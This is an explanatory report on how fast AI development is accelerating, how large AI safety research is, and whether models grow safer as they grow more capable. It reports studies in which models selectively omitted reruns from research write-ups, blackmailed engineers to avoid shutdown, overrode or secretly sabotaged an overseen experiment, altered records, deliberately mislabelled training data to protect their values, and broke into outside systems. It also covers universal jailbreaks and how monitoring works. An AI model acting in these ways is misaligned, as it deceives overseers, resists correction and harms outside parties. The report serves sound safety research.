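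METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear goals, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures from METR's report:

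| Estimate | Current growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR offered two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

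METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but suspected that other factors had played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

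Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. The redactions cover measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge the 80 percent figure. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capability and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

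### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

In spring 2026, Todd thought a one-off jump in compute might be enough to explain Anthropic's progress. Claude Mythos, the company's strongest model at the time, cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. A company can't repeat such a jump every few months. METR's later finding on training compute weakens this explanation, though METR has not published its reasoning.

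A sudden jump could still account for part of the trend. The results for released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's main estimate.

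After METR published its report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested on a comment page, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that Anthropic may have been a year late in getting the full benefit of reinforcement learning. In that case, AI assistance would explain much less of Anthropic's acceleration. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company roughly doubled its pace once.

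Epoch AI's published scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. Any second speed-up is hard to see in the industry as a whole. The record score rose at 18 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, faster than the trend of 14, but the rate falls to 15 if the count starts two months earlier, with GPT-5.

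However, neither the scores nor their timing can show why Anthropic sped up. METR, unlike nostalgebraist, saw internal evidence on that question. Both explanations could also be true. METR suspects that other factors contributed in late 2025, so reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Better AI makes research faster, but each discovery leaves harder ones for later, and whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose that developing one generation of models takes 12 months and that each generation requires twice as much research as the last. If each generation makes research three times as fast, the next ones take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6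 months. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, they take 16, 21 and 28 months, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce the doubling that METR found. Capability growth comes from training compute and methods together, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must more than double their pace. If methods normally supply a share m of the growth, they must improve

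1 + 1/m

times as fast. With m at one half, that is 3 times. With m at two thirds, it is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of research = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Without extra compute for experiments, making research go 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it now takes about 10 times as much, because ideas become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic's employees informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

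Those self-reports deserve caution because experienced software developers in an early 2025 METR experiment greatly overestimated how much AI tools helped them. The tools actually made them 20 percent slower. METR began a second experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The second experiment probably underestimates AI's benefit because it lost the developers who rely on AI most. Developers who run several AI agents at once are also hard to time. There is therefore no reliable experimental estimate of how current tools affect developers' speed.

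Estimates from informed outsiders have also been much lower than Cotra's. In the spring, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. METR's November estimate is well above that, so either AI's contribution grew very quickly within months or one of the estimates is wrong.

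Hardware also limits this feedback. In Cotra's formula, making labour 100 times as productive speeds up research only tenfold unless the compute for experiments grows too. If experiments matter more than Cotra assumes, a shortage of chips would slow the feedback sooner.

### Can AI do the research itself?

AI has to cut the time for the whole job by 90 percent to make a researcher ten times as fast. If a tenth of the job still took as long as before, the rest would have to take no time. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

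*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper by human researchers that introduced SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

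GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting older methods. Its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was only 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, although they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

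The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither model matched the paper's result. Astra came closest with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests the models were weak at carrying out ideas as well as at coming up with them.

The test covers a single technique, so it can't show how AI performs across the field. It also doesn't contradict METR's finding, because an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and analyses data can speed up a research team without being able to replace it. But the misleading write-ups reduce the benefit, since people must check whatever the AI reports.

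Tests of ordinary office work show a similar gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for human employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that even the two models with the highest ECI scores fell short of the standard for employees.

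## How much safety research is done, and how fast it grows

People estimate the size of safety research from the number of researchers, the papers they publish, and the money and compute they use. The results differ widely. Technical staff have grown by roughly 20 to 25 percent a year, while some kinds of funding more than tripled in one year.

### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who work half-time count as one.

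The author listed about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones, then guessed intuitively at the number of people in each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The larger technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute with an estimated 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30. The estimate for OpenAI is 15.

The number of technical safety researchers grew by 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2025, based on an exponential curve fitted to the estimates. That is probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, which inflates the early figures and makes later growth look slower. Growth from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is 26 percent a year, but that may be too high, since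 the later count covers more organisations.

Readers had larger objections to the totals. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that the post counts only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. It misses many academics and several Chinese groups. The researcher also put the Berkeley center's technical staff at about 18, while the list has 10. The author agreed that the count was only a proxy and asked for the names of missing organisations. Some entries are too high. The list credits Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the risks of advanced AI.

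One reader noticed that the author keeps raising the estimates for past years. In 2022 the author estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but the 2025 version puts the number above 100. The reader reasoned that if the author is still discovering people years after they joined the field, the true number of technical staff today may be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200. But part of the revision comes from the new assumption that each organisation's size stays constant, whereas the earlier model had each one start with one person and grow.

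Another reader estimated from a separate graph that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. At that rate, if technical safety staff grow by 21 percent a year, the ratio of safety to capability researchers falls by 7 to 14 percent a year. If safety staff grow by 26 percent and capability researchers by 30 percent, the ratio falls by only 3 percent. The data are too rough to distinguish a slow decline from no decline.

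Training programmes have grown much faster than the number of safety researchers. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 scholars and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. People with enough experience to lead a team remain scarce, and a short programme can't give newcomers that experience.

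### Papers

A count of papers includes work by researchers whom a list of organisations misses. In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

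| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Much of the growth came in 2024, when the number of safety papers rose 3.7-fold. The number doubled in 2025. Safety's share nearly tripled in 2024 and is still rising, but more slowly, by about a third between 2025 and 2026.

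Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail (298), and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four topics account for 73 percent of the safety papers. Only 34 papers study scheming and deception by AI systems, and 9 study control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Conference papers are a poor measure of work on these smaller topics, though, because much of it appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts.

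The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, and the line between safety and neighbouring classes such as truthfulness is unclear. A paper on a narrow technical weakness counts as much as one whose method protects every model a company sells. The researchers considered scoring each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judge this badly and that people disagree about it.

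The study also supports the complaint that headcounts miss much of the field. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the researchers could retrieve, only 150, or 16 percent, had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, 5 out of 9 did. The search probably missed about a tenth of these links, far too few to change this conclusion. Most safety papers now come from people outside the organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* tried to count, so the 21 percent growth rate describes the core of the field better than the whole.

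### Catching up or falling further behind

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew much faster than the number of other papers, but the conferences added far more of the others:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 101 | 744 | 643 | 2.7 times |
| Other papers | 6,518 | 11,505 | 4,987 | 1.33 times |
| All papers | 6,619 | 12,249 | 5,630 | 1.36 times |

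The yearly growth rates are square roots, because the increase took two years. For safety papers, √(744/101) ≈ 2.7.

Safety research appears to be catching up when measured by its ratio to other research, but falling further behind when measured by the difference in the number of papers. For every safety paper, the conferences accepted 65 other papers in 2023 and only 15 in 2025. Over the same period, the difference between the two groups grew from 6,417 papers to 10,761.

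Which of them is right depends on how much safety research the other papers make necessary. If the field needs one safety paper for every 20 others, it needed 326 in 2023 and had 101, while in 2025 it needed 575 and had 744, so the shortfall disappeared. If it needs one for every five, the shortfall grew from about 1,200 to about 1,560. Between those years, the number of other papers rose by 4,987 and the number of safety papers by 643, so the shortfall grew if the field needs more than about one safety paper for every eight others. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it surely differs from one kind of paper to another.

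The other papers are also a poor measure of capability research. Many have little to do with the most advanced models, and the companies that build those models keep their most valuable methods secret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure safety's share of AI companies' research from their publications. Commenters on the post objected that the companies publish hardly any of the work that improves their language models. If a company publishes its safety research but hides its capability research, counting its publications will overstate safety's share of its research.

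### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people in the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects more than $1 billion for 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

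The growth rate depends on what counts as safety. Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, or 3.4-fold, while the broader total doubled. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) uses a still broader definition and arrives at $409 million for 2025. Manifund, a platform for funding safety projects, also gives figures for other funders:

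| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
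| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

On these figures, philanthropic funding will more than triple in 2026, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017.

The 2026 total is uncertain. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the missing figure for Astralis makes growth look faster than it was. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and Manifund's $250 million figure is an estimate.

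Funding commitments also increase before research does. Coefficient Giving recently approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, which must hire people before it can spend the money on research. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more compute. If funding triples, the number of researchers may therefore grow by much less, though they may be better equipped. Coefficient Giving says its own staff's time now limits it more than money does.

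Future funding depends heavily on how well the AI industry does. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading developers lost 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, depends on AI. If so, a crash would cut the budgets of the organisations that scrutinise AI companies. It might also slow the companies, in which case the field could need less money.

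### Governments and companies

Government grants for safety research look small beside these sums. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has just over £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropists. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Its current round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

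Governments do more safety research through their own staff, and lists of grants leave out the budgets for this work. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became the AI Security Institute, which has the largest staff of any technical organisation in the 2025 headcount.

Company spending on safety research is the largest gap in the data. One estimate for 2023 is that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, spent a total of $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This is the estimated size of their safety teams multiplied by about twice the average salary, to allow for offices, compute and other costs. The companies have since grown so much that the figure is of little use for estimating spending in 2026.

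Any ratio of safety spending to capability spending is close to guesswork without company budgets. Dividing the $1.85 billion of philanthropic funding by the $777 billion that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to invest in 2026 gives about 0.24 percent. But the first figure excludes everything the companies spend on safety, and the second includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers.

### Compute inside and outside the companies

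In September 2026, Anthropic published one of the few direct measurements of how a leading developer divides its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this allocation and gives Anthropic's own figures. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

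According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that the share of compute used for safety research does not measure the company's total effort on safety, because such research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher who spends a month studying one model's internal workings may use very few chips. One week is also a short sample, since a large training run would lower the share and a gap between runs would raise it.

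A small share of a huge budget can still be a lot of money. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic's split between research and customers isn't public, but at OpenAI in 2025 about half the compute served users. If the same holds for Anthropic, the safety share is worth

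$40 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $1.2 billion a year

which is more than Coefficient Giving's entire commitment for 2025. And if Anthropic's research budget grows fourfold in a year, its safety compute will double even if safety's share falls from 6 percent to 3.

The figure also depends on where Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a standard definition for rules that would limit the compute companies use for capability work. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape such limits, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability than let capability work pass as safety. Under such a strict definition, Anthropic's share could be lower than 6 percent.

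Researchers outside the companies have far less compute. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers them free use of 80 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, which together do about as much arithmetic as 25 H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers much more, $250 million worth of compute over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). That averages $50 million a year, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in about 11 hours.

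### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with it told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent.

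Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A fifth of what it had at the end of 2023 would be about 1.2 percent of what it had at the end of 2025. The real percentage could be somewhat higher, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

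In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring models at work may prevent harm, but it isn't research and doesn't fulfil the earlier 20 percent pledge.

### Where more safety compute could come from

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where that compute should come from. In the model, a developer divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers makes their service worse but does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking chips from capability research delays each new capability. This gives safety research more time,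 but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer at each level of risk.

In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one percentage point more. Gan assumes these starting probabilities and also assumes that extra compute produces useful safety knowledge. If safety research needs ideas and experienced people more than chips, as Anthropic's caveat suggests it might, the same transfer of compute would reduce the risk by less.

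## Whether models become safer as they become more capable

Staff, money and compute matter only for what they achieve. A simple formula connects a model's behaviour to the harm it does:

expected harm = failure rate × number of actions × damage per failure

Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one. If people use it twice as much, and each failure does twice the damage because the model works on more important systems, total expected harm doubles (½ × 2 × 2 = 2), even though each action is less likely to fail.

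The number of actions AI models take is probably growing fast. If it grew 4.6-fold in a year, like the world's capacity to run AI agents, the failure rate would have to fall by 78 percent to keep expected harm from rising, and by 89 percent if the damage per failure also doubled. Longer tasks are also more likely to include a failure. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 actions has about a 1 percent chance of failing at least once in a ten-action task, but a 63 percent chance in a 1,000-action task. Halving the failure rate would still leave a 39 percent chance in the longer task.

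Recorded incidents fit this pattern loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that the AI Incident Database logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Incidents rose 55 percent while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled, so incidents per unit of computing power fell by about half. However, the database depends on human editors and mostly English-language news, and it includes scams in which the AI did what the scammer wanted.

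### Barak's four graphs

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak argues that models are improving while the gap widens. He calls the graphs fake because he drew them in early 2026 from his "intuitions" rather than from data, so they illustrate his position but are not evidence for it.

Barak thinks models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes work. He lists vulnerability to attack, dishonesty and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the developers did not intend) as unsolved problems. Developers also need to learn how to align and monitor large numbers of agents working together, since most alignment work has dealt with one model in one conversation.

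Barak's most hopeful observation is that models' alignment has kept improving even though they have become too capable for people to supervise reliably at scale. Because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, developers can use one to monitor another. If models began to scheme or collude, he warns, alignment would become hard even to measure, because they already have a good deal of information about their own situation. He also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to finish alignment research by themselves. In the meantime, companies will keep giving them work with more responsibility, including research on the next models.

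Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

### Safeguards against misuse

The clearest progress is in stopping people from using models to do harm. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, using requests whose answers could help someone misuse biology. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much work. Between the two releases, several companies added safety training and real-time monitoring, and began fixing known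 jailbreaks faster.

Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the testers found universal jailbreaks for both, as they did for every other system they tested. The seven hours of expert work required will deter a casual user but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Once found, a universal jailbreak keeps working across requests until the company fixes it.

The progress was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some equally recent systems, and a model's safeguards could be much weaker on other subjects than on biology. Safeguards offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can cheaply undo the refusal training and switch off any monitoring.

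More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Scores on some other safety benchmarks track capability closely. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

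Meanwhile, a successful jailbreak has become more useful to an attacker. In the December 2025 report, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reports a later estimate by the institute of 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Hours of jailbreaking and hours of hacking measure different things, so one trend can't be subtracted from the other.

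Good safeguards on the leading models still delay unprotected access to new capabilities. As a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, less careful developers eventually offer it without safeguards. In late 2025, open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading models. UK AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

Alignment training addresses harm that no user asked for. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Claude did this and how to stop it.

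They traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, but in the blackmail test the model acts as an agent with tools. In this unfamiliar setting it apparently fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

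The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They counted the training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
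| The same, with the reasons for it | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting almost the same temptation as in the test made surprisingly little difference. Examples in which the assistant explained its values worked far better. Examples in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma matched the best result with a 28th as much text, even though they resembled the test much less. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

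In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have erased it. Anthropic has used such methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which did not misbehave in these tests.

These results show that developers can fix a known failure quickly, but also that a test score can improve more than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack, and that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out catastrophic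 behaviour in untested situations.

### New scenarios, new failures

Two months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in new fictional scenarios. In one, a project leader at an AI company has overruled an agent's objection to a planned experiment. In another, the founder of a failed company asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment from investors.

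In a third experiment, the model judges whether another AI obeyed its instructions. The other AI had refused on moral grounds, so the correct label is "non-compliant". But according to the prompt, developers will use examples with that label to train such refusals away.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered company records | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 | 62% |
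| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

No model did well in all three scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment most often but almost never gave a false label. The Claude models rarely helped to hide the payment, yet they mislabelled most of the transcripts. An overall ranking of these models by "alignment" would depend on which scenarios the testers chose.

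Not every new Claude Opus model improved on the last. Opus 4.8 interfered less and altered fewer records than Opus 4.6, but it gave more false labels. Each model had only 20 runs in the first two scenarios, so small differences there are not meaningful. All of these Claude models came after Anthropic adopted the training that eliminated blackmail.

The failures also varied in severity. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment and presented it as normal in 11 of its 20 runs. Apart from one run of Kimi K2.6, the other models that interfered told the team what they had done. The models that disclosed their interference still overrode the people in charge, though some people may sympathise with them.

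Many of the false labels were clearly deliberate. When the prompt reversed the consequences, so that the correct label would protect the refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent. Stricter instructions cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 86 to 7 percent, largely because it then declined to give any label, which Anthropic's rules allow. Sonnet 4.6 still gave false labels 27 percent of the time even when the prompt explicitly allowed it to decline. Training that gives a model firmer values may also give it a reason to protect them, though this experiment does not test that explanation.

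Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until models failed, so the failure rates they found do not predict how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The transcripts in the labelling experiment also involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

Tests closer to ordinary use were more reassuring. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue their own goals. The models schemed only when the prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal, and even then only sometimes. The two studies are compatible, because Gemini can behave well by default and still sabotage an experiment in a scenario that makes it the project's unofficial technical leader and gives it a grievance.

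The remaining disagreement is about how far good training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues showed that advice given in chats can improve an agent's behaviour. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The most careful training apparently carries over further than most, but nobody can yet predict how far.

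### Failures that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their safety tests had harmed outsiders. OpenAI reported in July that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

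Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

During a UK AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most testing about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

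Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, which would be a low failure rate for most software, but it was enough to harm several organisations. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to carry out attacks. Still, the incidents show that the number of actions in the harm formula has to include those taken before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). For this reason, some testers want outside scrutiny to begin during training. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk".

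### Models that recognise tests

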